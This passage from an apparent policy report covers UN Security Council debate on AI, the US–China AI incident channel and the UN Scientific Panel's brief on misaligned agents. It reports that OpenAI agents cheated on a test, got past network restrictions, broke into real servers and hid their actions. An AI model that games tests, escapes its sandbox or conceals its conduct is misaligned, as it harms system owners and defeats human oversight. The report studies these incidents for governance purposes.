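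Russia sent its deputy ambassador, who said that reducing the risks of AI begins with human control over what it does, and that each state should decide on those controls for itself. He wanted international dialogue to be limited to governments, include all of them and proceed by consensus. Consensus would let any government block a rule, a power that only the five permanent members have in the Council. Limiting talks to governments would also exclude companies, which hold most of the evidence. Russia wanted national control, as the United States did, but attached more conditions to the talks.

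### The elected members and the lack of a text

Liberia, one of the ten Council members serving two-year terms, clearly supported France's case. Its ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, said the Council could not wait for a collapse before organising a defence, and that any technology affecting war-fighting, sovereignty and geopolitical stability is "squarely within the purview of the Council". That is a very broad test for what belongs in the Council, since satellites, mobile phones and container ships also affect all three. Brown also warned against both too much regulation and too little.

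Three more elected members, Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia, had signed the joint call two days before the meeting, so they had already publicly backed mandatory testing and exploring an international institution. Greece had taken a more cautious step on 31 December 2025, when it made a joint statement on AI and international peace with France, Denmark and Slovenia, which was then leaving the Council. According to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, the four recognised AI's potential for peace and security and the significant risks of using it irresponsibly.

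A statement by four members does not represent the Council's position. The September meeting apparently produced no text, since press reports mention neither a resolution nor a presidential statement. A briefing does not require a text, and agreeing on one would have been difficult, because a presidential statement needs the consent of all 15 members and Kratsios had rejected the direction France wanted to take. Security Council Report had noted in 2025 that members held different views on the Council's role in AI threats, and the incidents since then had not settled those differences.

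### From Article 39 to a binding order

If members did want to act, they would have to go through several steps under the UN Charter:

1. **Raising the matter.** Any UN member can bring a situation to the Council's attention. As with France's briefing, no permanent member can veto putting it on the agenda.
2. **Finding a threat.** Under Article 39, the Council decides whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter does not define a "threat to the peace", so the finding is largely a political judgement. It needs nine votes and no veto.
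3. **Choosing measures.** The finding opens up the powers in Chapter VII. Article 40 covers temporary steps to stop a situation from getting worse. Article 41 covers measures without armed force, such as sanctions or cutting off trade and communications. Article 42 allows military action. A permanent member can veto any of these.
4. **Carrying them out.** Member states must apply what the Council has decided, usually through their own laws.

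An abstention by a permanent member does not count as a veto. The Charter requires a country that is party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully, but that rule does not cover decisions under Chapter VII. So the United States could veto an order aimed at an American AI company, and China could veto one aimed at a Chinese company. Since 2022 the General Assembly has met to debate each veto within ten working days, but it can only make recommendations.

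The most useful precedents for AI are two resolutions under which the Council ordered every state to change its laws. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, resolution 1373 obliged states to criminalise the financing of terrorism. Resolution 1540 of 2004 obliged them to prevent terrorists and other private groups from obtaining nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution could order states to make developers isolate their tests of AI agents and inform any country whose systems an agent enters. It would apply to OpenAI through US law. In 2004 some governments objected that 15 countries were making law for everyone, and they would object to a resolution on AI for the same reason.

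### Case one: a pathogen made with help from AI

If a terrorist group used an AI model to help it make a pathogen and released it, and the disease spread to several countries, the Council would have little trouble finding a threat to the peace. Resolution 1540 already covers biological weapons, and in 2014 the Council declared the Ebola outbreak in Africa a threat to international peace and security, even though nobody had caused it deliberately.

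This case best supports France's argument to the Council about dual-use expertise. But the Council could act on the pathogen without discussing the AI model. AI would matter mainly in deciding what to order afterwards and who else was responsible.

The people who released the pathogen would bear the main responsibility. A government that had helped them would have broken international law, and one that had let them work might have failed in its duties under resolution 1540. The developer's position is less clear, but a court might hold it liable if it had ignored a known weakness in its safeguards. The developer's home country would not be responsible just because the company was based there. In general, a state is responsible for a private company's conduct only if it directed or controlled that conduct, though it can also be at fault for neglecting its own duties.

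The Council could freeze the group's assets and order all states to cooperate with an investigation. It could also require states to make AI companies keep relevant records and block dangerous biological requests, and to make sellers of synthetic DNA check orders. Investigators would need the AI company's records to establish how much the model had helped. If the group had downloaded an open model and run it on its own computers, the developer would have no such records.

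Agreement would be most likely if no state had supported the attackers, because all five permanent members would feel threatened. Even then, agreement could be slow. The Council took until July 2020 to pass its first resolution on Covid-19, partly because the United States and China disagreed about whether to mention the World Health Organization.

If one permanent member accused another, the Council would probably do nothing. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention can complain to the Council about a breach. Russia was the first to do so, in 2022, over US-supported laboratories in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

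An order on AI and biology would be most valuable before an attack, but without a recent disaster, the United States could more easily dismiss it as global governance.

### Case two: an agent that nobody sent

In the second case, a company's agent enters a foreign government's computers without anyone intending it to. Something close to this happened to Australia when OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare portal.

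It is hard to hold anyone responsible for the intrusion because no one intended it. An agent is not a person in law, so a court cannot punish it. Laws against hacking usually apply to people who meant to gain access without permission, which complicates the Australian inquiry into possible criminal charges. A negligence claim against the company could be easier to prove. The United States did not direct the agent, so the intrusion does not count as an act of the United States merely because the company is American.

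A state can still have a duty to prevent harm from its territory. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning. The court said that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate other countries' rights. Governments disagree about how far this duty applies to computer networks, and in the Medicare case someone would have to show that the US government knew of the danger. That will become easier to argue with each incident that companies disclose, because governments will have had more warning that AI systems can escape from tests.

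The Ebola finding showed that Article 39 does not require anyone to be at fault. This supports the argument in Barrot's later article that models which act outside their designers' limits are a threat in themselves. It is harder to show that the danger is serious enough. An agent that reads health statistics does not threaten international peace, but one that shut down a country's hospitals or electricity for days might, as might one that entered a nuclear power's military network. That country could mistake the intrusion for an attack by a rival and retaliate before anyone had explained the error. Preventing that kind of escalation is the Council's traditional work.

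The Council could order states to make companies isolate their tests, report an escape within a fixed number of hours and give investigators access to the agent's records. Those orders would fit the summer's incidents better than sanctions. But they would need the consent of the country the agent came from. For the most capable agents, where an order would be most useful, that is usually the United States or China, and either could veto it.

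Albanese spoke to Altman and announced an inquiry in Australia instead of taking the country's complaint to the Council. For a limited intrusion by a company based in an allied country, that was probably quicker and more effective than a Council debate would have been.

### "Aware but Unwired"

On 9 September, two weeks before the French meeting, the Center on International Cooperation published *Aware but Unwired*, a study of the Council and AI. It argues that the Council has noticed AI's risks and opportunities but lacks the means to deal with either. The Council was built for threats from known actors whose conduct can be traced to them. In conflicts that involve AI, private companies matter more, outsiders can't easily see how the systems work, and the attacker may be hard to identify.

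The study lists five gaps:

- **Expertise.** The Council has no regular source of technical advice on AI risks. It depends on whoever the month's president invites.
- **Country work.** Most of the Council's business concerns particular conflicts, and its discussions of them don't consistently cover AI.
- **Responsibility.** The existing mechanisms struggle to establish who is behind harm that involves AI.
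- **Article 39.** The Council has not worked out when a danger from AI would count as a threat to the peace.
- **Its own use of AI.** The Council lags behind the rest of the UN in using AI for tasks such as mediation, peacekeeping and monitoring sanctions.

The Center considers a new subsidiary body, such as a committee on AI with its own experts, an unrealistic remedy because it would require agreement among the permanent members that does not currently exist. It says the same of a new agenda item. The September speeches support this view. A Council committee is the sort of structure that Kratsios opposed, and Russia wanted states to decide on their own controls.

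The Center proposes that the Council adapt its existing tools. Members could hold regular briefings on AI and ask for an assessment of AI's role in each conflict they discuss. The experts who monitor sanctions could look for violations that involve AI. Members could also clarify how AI relates to Article 39, so they don't have to start that argument during an emergency.

These proposals would work better for AI in war than for the danger that France raised in September. If an armed group uses AI to choose targets, the Council can discuss it along with the conflict. An agent that escapes from a test in California isn't part of any conflict on the Council's agenda, and the United States would not accept a country review of itself. The gap over responsibility is also different. OpenAI eventually identified the agents as its own, so the source of the Medicare break-in was known, but nobody had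 decided to carry it out. For frontier AI, the most useful proposals are regular briefings and a clearer reading of Article 39. If members tried to put that reading in an agreed text, they could still run into the same disagreement as over a new committee.

Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) had reached a similar verdict in March, concluding that the Council is "not yet wired for purpose". The study covers cyberattacks and other technologies as well as AI. It looks at how members can raise such incidents when formal discussion is difficult, and recommends a working group that includes participants from outside government to share information and analysis.

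Council members soon tried something similar. An informal group of experts on technology and security first met on 18 November, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). This is consistent with the Center's judgement, because an informal group does not need the formal agreement that a subsidiary body does, and it cannot take decisions for the Council. The new group could begin to fill the first gap, on expertise. Council members set a precedent in 2020 when they created an informal expert group on climate and security, which continued to meet after Russia vetoed a resolution on the subject in December 2021.

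### The Council's other work on AI in 2026

The informal dialogue on 2 September was about practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts, so it dealt more with the opportunities than with the possibility of people losing control of an AI system.

On 11 September the Council marked 25 years since the attacks on New York and Washington with a briefing on counter-terrorism. According to Global Issues, the expected subjects included militants' growing use of AI, drones and encrypted platforms to recruit members and plan attacks. Members were also due to adopt a presidential statement, their first on terrorism in five years, after reportedly tense talks over naming specific groups and over new wording on technology. All five permanent members oppose terrorism in general, and the Council has had counter-terrorism bodies since 2001. If wording on technology was hard to agree on even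 in a statement on terrorism, a separate text on frontier AI would be harder.

The Council returned to new technology on 29 October, in an open debate on shipping. The debate covered how drones, autonomous vessels and cyberattacks could endanger sea lanes and how technology could protect them, Global Issues reported.

AI featured more prominently in the 24 November open debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change. Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier AI systems, shared methods to evaluate and verify their risks, and a multilateral framework with independent oversight. He compared AI to aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which people trust because governments hold their makers to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

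He named three dangers to peace from unregulated AI. One was its use on the battlefield, where algorithms increasingly influence decisions about whom to kill. Another was falsehoods, because "parties that cannot agree on what is real cannot agree on peace". The last was a race, driven by commercial interests and geopolitical rivalry, that includes competition for energy, water and minerals. He also said that humans alone must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

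A week before the debate, about 100 countries tried and failed in Geneva to start negotiations on a binding agreement on lethal autonomous weapons, which Guterres called "killer robots" in his September speech. He repeated his call for those negotiations to begin urgently.

Loss of control came up again in November, but only briefly. Fu Cong said that countries must deal with the risks that arise within AI itself and from its use, and must ensure that AI always remains under human control (Xinhua's Chinese-language report). That comes close to the subject of the French meeting. Guterres spoke about control mainly as a matter of who decides to use force, although his baselines for frontier systems could also cover an agent that escapes from a test. Neither man mentioned the summer's break-ins in the remarks Xinhua reported.

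## The US–China channel for AI incidents

Xi Jinping began his state visit to Washington on 23 September, the same day Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that dialogue on AI must not drift towards global governance. By the end of the visit, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a line of communication for AI incidents. No other government took part, and the deal did not need UN approval.

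### How the two governments got there

AI had been on the two presidents' agenda since Trump's visit to China in May. Later that month, an assessment from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai concluded that the visit had brought AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks and that the long-term prospects for cooperation were promising. The two governments agreed after the visit to hold a dialogue on AI, according to *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网). In a speech on 23 June, covered in the same article, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead. He added that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was in the lead.

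Bessent also led the American side in New York on 20 September, when he and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, mainly to discuss trade. The Americans proposed a "notification mechanism" through which each government would warn the other of AI incidents that threatened national security, according to *What's the US–China AI 'hotline' that Trump plans to pitch to Xi* (2026), an Al Jazeera article republished by the Dominican Republic Post. Bessent told reporters that the two leading AI powers needed to move "from opaque to more transparency". The Chinese negotiators left without speaking to the press. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covered the subject in one sentence and did not mention the proposal.

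The next day Trump had still not decided whether to approve the "hotline", according to sources cited in *Trump to decide whether to green light US-China artificial intelligence 'hotline' agreement* (Lawrence and Nitzberg, 2026). On 22 September he told the General Assembly that he rejected any international supervision of AI. On 24 September he discussed AI with Xi at the White House.

According to a Chinese-language report by Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, Xi said that the two countries compete in AI but have even more room to cooperate, and that each should develop its strengths without putting up defences against the other. The remark about defences was probably aimed at American limits on chip exports. Xi wanted the two governments to keep discussing risks and benefits, prevent the misuse of AI together and keep the technology under human control. In the same account, Trump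 replied that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more. But he also said during the visit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### The two official texts

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit came out late on the evening of 25 September. The Chinese version, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), followed the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both passages on AI, which are three sentences each and almost identical:

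| | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The sides "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

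The close match suggests that diplomats negotiated the wording together, but the two governments issued separate announcements and apparently signed nothing. A few hours before the fact sheet appeared, three analysts at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, wrote that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, which was technically still true the next morning.

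The two governments' accounts differ most visibly in what they call the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). China's Foreign Ministry did not repeat this and wrote "AI" throughout. On 29 September Trump signed an order making the same change, according to another White House *Fact Sheet* (2026), so the American wording follows domestic policy. The term's double meaning could matter in an emergency, because an official who wanted to avoid making a call could argue that the incident involved only an ordinary agent, not a superintelligence.

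The dates also differ slightly. A meeting in October would have met the American deadline but not the Chinese one. Both governments wrote of the "next" exchange, which implies they counted an earlier one, probably the New York talks.

AI was seventh of the eight points on China's list. Below the list, the ministry said the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. If an AI agent entered a military network, officials would therefore have to choose between the AI channel and the military one.

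### What a working channel needs

A telephone number or a secure mailbox is the easy part. Before an emergency, the governments also have to settle at least five questions:

| Requirement | What it decides | In the September texts |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an incident | Whether a break-in that causes no damage counts | No. Both use the word "incidents" without explaining it. |
| Trigger | Whether to call on suspicion or only after confirmation | No |
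| Named operators | Who answers at three in the morning, and whom they can wake | No |
| Time limit | How long the other side may take to reply | No |
| Disclosure rule | What the caller must reveal, and what the recipient may do with it | No |

In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Bessent narrowed the first question slightly in November when he described a direct way for either government to notify the other swiftly of a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). "Swiftly" refers to how fast the warning should be sent and does not oblige the other government to answer.

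The two sides may have settled more than they have announced, since few governments would publish the name of a duty officer or the details of a secure connection. But AI companies would have to know the definition of an incident. If the threshold is secret, a developer that discovers a break-in by its own agent cannot judge whether to alert its government.

The threshold for a call is hard to set. A rule based on an agent's behaviour could produce so many minor reports that an important one is missed, while a rule based on harm would delay the first call until after the damage. A rule based on which systems the agent entered could avoid both problems. It would require a call after any unauthorised entry into a power grid, hospital or military system in the other country, even if the agent had done no harm.

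### The military line between Washington and Beijing

The two countries have arranged direct lines before. In 1997 Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed to create a secure telephone link, and since 2008 the two militaries have had a hotline for senior defence officials during dangerous incidents. Each side has 48 hours to respond on the military line, and US officials have complained that sometimes nobody picks up, according to the Dominican Republic Post.

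The best-known failure came in February 2023, when Beijing declined Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart after the United States shot down a suspected Chinese surveillance balloon. China's defence ministry later said the American action had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The equipment was working, but Beijing expected the United States to earn a conversation by good behaviour, while Washington thought talking was most necessary when relations were bad.

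The AI channel could fail in the same way, and a 48-hour limit would be far too long for it. At the average pace of the Hugging Face break-in, agents would take roughly 7,000 more actions before the other government's deadline.

Press reports also compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which was really a teleprinter link. The United States and the Soviet Union set it up in 1963, and their leaders used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967 to explain what their forces were doing. Its founding memorandum was also short, but unlike the September texts on AI, it specified the equipment and the cable route and made each government responsible for delivering messages promptly to its leader.

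### If an American agent entered a Chinese network

Suppose a company in California is testing an agent's hacking skills and the agent finds a way onto the internet. It enters the office network of a Chinese power company, copies some documents and takes several passwords. Neither government wanted this to happen.

To be useful, an American warning would have to include at least the following:

- which company's agent it was, and when it got out
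- which servers it was working from, so that Chinese engineers could block them
- what it was looking for and which passwords it had taken
- whether the company had stopped it, and how to recognise any copies still running

The company holds nearly all of this information, and the US government may have none of it. So a channel between governments would not have given Australia an earlier warning of the Medicare break-in unless OpenAI had also been required to report to the US government.

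Even if the US government knew what had happened, it might hesitate to tell China. Explaining how the agent got in would reveal what American models can do and point out a weakness in a Chinese network that American intelligence agencies might prefer to leave open. An admission could also expose the company to legal claims and give Beijing a grievance to use in trade talks.

If Chinese engineers noticed the intruding agent first, their government would have to send Washington times, addresses and a list of affected systems, and ask whether the agent was American. That would show how well China detects intrusions and which of its systems are weak. If Beijing suspected a deliberate operation, a call would also warn the spies that they had been seen. China's security services might prefer to watch the agent quietly and learn how it worked.

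China might not believe the answer, because a government whose spies had been caught would also say "It was an accident." A warning that arrives before the victim has noticed anything is much more convincing than a later explanation, because a spy agency would rarely report its own successful break-in. The Americans could also announce the exact minute when the company would shut the agent down, so that Chinese engineers could see whether the activity stopped. If it did, that would show that the company controlled the agent, but not that the break-in was an accident.

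According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the United States and China have no shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice and no common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical event for an attack.

An openly published model would be even harder to handle, because its developer cannot trace or stop downloaded copies. It is unclear whether Bessent's phrase about a country's own models would cover a Chinese model that someone in a third country downloaded and that then broke into an American hospital's computer systems.

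### A habit of talking

The best argument for the deal is that it includes the two countries with the strongest AI developers. Neither has joined the call begun by Finland and Norway, and either could veto a binding Security Council order. The channel also avoids the American objection to global governance, because no third party would set rules or inspect anyone.

Its supporters mostly present it as a beginning. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's post on the summit, emphasises practice before an emergency. Operators of the Moscow line, for example, sent each other test messages every hour, so they would have discovered a fault long before a crisis. Officials who have already discussed several minor incidents are also more likely to recognise what is unusual about a new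 one. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, told Al Jazeera that sharing information on threats was "an obvious win for both sides" and called the proposal "a productive first step".

Wang Zichen, deputy secretary-general of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, welcomed the summit's results for a similar reason. He told Wu, in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), that personal diplomacy between the leaders was important, but that the emphasis on working-level contacts, military dialogue and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". He was speaking about the summit as a whole, and his point applies to the AI channel only if the channel gets a permanent staff. Until then, the channel depends on the two presidents getting on well, which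 is the weakness he hoped such arrangements would correct.

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hinder progress. Both sides have shown such distrust. Before the summit, Trump called existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the race, while China's leadership and state-backed media accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of "fearmongering" to help the United States, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. A government that sees warnings about AI as a trick may also distrust warnings it receives through the channel.

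The deal is also very limited. The dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out. A hotline cannot stop a company from training a more dangerous model or make it isolate its tests better, and the two governments have announced no separate talks on limits. They could use the channel to deflect calls for regulation without addressing the causes of the incidents.

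Other countries get no warnings directly from the channel, and neither the US nor China has promised to pass any on, although the victims of the summer's incidents included an Australian government portal and a German wiki. The two governments could share warnings voluntarily, or let other countries join once the channel works. For now, a country such as Australia still has to rely on an email from the company.

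### Shenzhen, and the exchange due in November

On 10 November, Bessent gave the most detailed public account of the dialogue so far. He told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that its purpose was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command". China had not publicly listed either subject. Discussing pre-release testing would bring the talks closer to the Finnish and Norwegian call, but exchanging methods would not commit either side to using them.

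Bessent also said that the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This wording fits the summer's break-ins better than his remarks in Washington, which had put more weight on people misusing the technology.

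Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions neither the incident channel nor a session of the dialogue. The two sides did agree to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between them, which could include AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with strong interest but had not gone into a definition. The claim about guardrails needs caution because Xinhua did not report any such agreement and BigGo Finance did not specify what the guardrails would require.

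Whether the promised November exchange took place depends on what counts as an exchange. The presidents talked about AI in November, and both governments may consider that enough to fulfill the promise. But as of 17 November they had not announced a separate date for the dialogue, and by early December there was apparently no public record of a meeting between the officials or experts who would have to work out the details. Nor had either government announced that the incident channel was operating.

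The dispute over chips worsened at the same time, as Washington tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips for China just before the Shenzhen meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described the two leaders holding hands and hugging briefly, but no settlement on AI chips or export controls. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the new restrictions as a test of how far relations could improve. The restrictions need not prevent an incident channel, which is more useful between rivals than between friends, but they give China a reason to withhold technical information that might show how far its developers have got with fewer chips.

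The next opportunity is the G20 summit in December, at Trump's golf club in Miami. Xi said in September that he intended to attend, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. It would be the two presidents' fourth meeting of the year, a frequency Bessent called historic in the speech reported in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Neither government appears to have announced plans for AI in Miami, and the leaders will also need time to discuss trade, because their tariff truce is due to expire in January.

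## The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI

The UN has two new bodies on AI that serve all its members, unlike the channel between Washington and Beijing, which only those two governments can use. The Scientific Panel assesses evidence. In the Global Dialogue, governments discuss AI policy with companies, researchers and civil society. Neither body makes rules. In November António Guterres asked governments to go further and agree on a common framework for managing AI risks.

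### From an advisory report to resolution 79/325

In 2023 Guterres convened a High-Level Advisory Body on AI to propose what the UN could do about the technology. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, published in September 2024, recommended a scientific panel, similar to those that assess climate change and atomic radiation, and a recurring policy dialogue that would draw on the panel's work. That same month, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation in which they promised to create both.

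Turning the promise into a mandate took another eleven months. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations, and on 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, meaning no government asked for a vote. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the text as a compromise. Many developing countries wanted governments to shape the Panel, while many Western states wanted independent experts chosen on merit. Governments also excluded military uses of AI from the mandate.

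The consensus soon broke down. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected global governance of AI, and the next day his government stayed away from the launch of the Dialogue. The Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay opposed.

### How the Scientific Panel works

The Panel has 40 members from all regions. Guterres proposed them from a pool of more than 2,600 candidates across 140 countries, and the Assembly appointed them, as Shein reported in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* (2026). They serve in a personal capacity, so their governments cannot instruct them. Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, co-chair the Panel.

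The panel's members may study the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI only outside the military. This excludes autonomous weapons, though civilian and military uses are hard to separate when a hospital and an army can use the same model.

The Panel shares its findings with governments through an annual report for the Global Dialogue and shorter thematic briefs in between. The Assembly also held an informal meeting on the Panel's work on 19 June, according to an unofficial transcript from the United Nations (2026). Bengio spoke to the Security Council in September.

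No government has to approve what the Panel writes. UN staff provide logistical and other support but do not direct the research or review the findings, according to the Panel's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). By contrast, governments approve the summary of each UN climate panel report line by line before publication, which takes a long time but makes the text hard for them to disown later. The AI panel can publish much faster, but any government that dislikes a finding can say it never agreed to it.

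The Panel's reports must be relevant to policy but must not prescribe it. The Panel has no right to enter a laboratory, test an unreleased model or demand a company's records. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the co-chairs also chose not to make recommendations in their first report, arguing that recommendations would politicise the evidence.

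That preliminary report came out on 1 July. The Panel found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China had about 15 percent. It also found that the software tasks agents can handle were doubling in size every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control agents lagged behind. The Panel warned that policymakers need evidence to act, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). An annual report is a slow way to follow a technology that changes this quickly, though the thematic briefs partly make up for that.

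### The brief on misaligned AI agents

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief on 21 September, the same day as the joint call and two days before the Council's briefing. The brief covers misaligned agents, which pursue goals that conflict with what people intended, and uses the break-in at Hugging Face as its case study. According to the summary in the Panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the evidence came from disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an independent investigation by the testing organisation METR, and wider research.

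Researchers had long warned that three conditions together could lead to a loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. The Panel found all three in the summer's events. OpenAI's agents tried to get a high score on a test by cheating, they were skilled enough to get past the network restrictions, and the set-up let them reach the internet and each other. They broke into real servers, and no human directed the individual steps. Bengio said the conditions had met "in a real system, not a laboratory".

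The Panel drew two lessons. The more obvious one is that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The more serious one is that current training methods can produce agents that pursue their own goals, deliberately break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Better isolation would fix the first problem but might not be enough for the second, because an agent that understands a safeguard may be able to plan around it. The Panel therefore concluded that stopping these agents does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones.

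The Panel also argued that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern. This is a better reason to share reports across borders than the size of any one incident. For example, the flood of packages at RubyGems looked like a local nuisance until outsiders connected it with OpenAI's other cases.

In the brief, the Panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It presented practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options without recommending any, so Bengio's request to the Council for government licences was his own. Much of the evidence came from OpenAI, the company with most to lose from it. The publicity was less careful than the research and made claims that one incident at one company cannot support. The press release announced that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling",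 and Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a reprint from the UN's news service, described "current firewalls" as unravelling.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) raised a sharper objection in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, arguing that the system did not fail. They say harmful shortcuts were the logical result of OpenAI giving its agents a fixed goal, taking away the legitimate ways to reach it and enforcing few rules. In their view, the Panel treated a company's misconduct as a technical mystery and should have put more weight on ordinary liability law, which makes companies pay for damage they cause. They also object that the Panel explained that words such as "cheat" and "goal" are only shorthand, but then wrote that agents had willingly made a "sacrifice" for the group.

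The complaint about language is fair. The argument about blame is less convincing, because the Panel did trace the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". OpenAI can be at fault for training a model that cheats, and the model may still cheat after OpenAI has repaired its network. Liability alone would also have done little for the summer's victims. A victim has to know who caused the damage and have lost enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile. RubyGems did not know whose agents had flooded it, and the Australian government learned about the Medicare portal from OpenAI. Unless companies also have a duty to report, many cases would never reach a court.

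### The first Global Dialogue, in Geneva

The Dialogue first met on 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva. Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, chaired it. More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. More than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations also attended. Tanner and colleagues call it the first international AI forum where all 193 member states sat at the same table, but CADE's figure suggests that about 30 of them sent no delegation.

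Guterres later said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in a discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). That is about two thirds of those present. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. This was low-level representation, but the United States had no representative at the launch ten months earlier.

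In preparation, the organisers held six months of consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked capacity-building first, meaning help with computing power, skills and institutions, whereas most other groups put safety first. Governments answer to citizens who want jobs and services, and many have no AI developer to regulate. The speeches in New York were also divided between access and safety, but that division was not between governments and other groups.

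After the meeting, the co-chairs reported "four areas of emerging convergence". One was that AI holds promise for development as long as countries weigh its risks and build their own capacity. Another was that gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The co-chairs also referred several times in their summary to human rights, the protection of children and cooperation beyond governments.

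Almost any government could accept these points, but none had to, because resolution 79/325 made the Dialogue a forum for discussion, not negotiation. The co-chairs wrote the summary, so "convergence" is their impression of two days of speeches and does not bind any country.

One practical result was an improved online catalogue of the UN's own AI projects, which officials presented on the second day. According to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, an automatic transcript, they counted 623 capacity-building initiatives across 66 parts of the UN, and only 87 of the initiatives involved more than one part.

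The harder questions go to the second session, in New York in May 2027. By then the Panel's next annual report should be ready, and governments will be reviewing the Global Digital Compact at high level. They will also have to decide the Dialogue's future. Participants in a forum that Tanner and colleagues summarised pointed out that the Dialogue's mandate covers only one more meeting, while the Panel has three years. People usually describe the Dialogue as annual, though.

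### Guterres's AI Risk Management Framework

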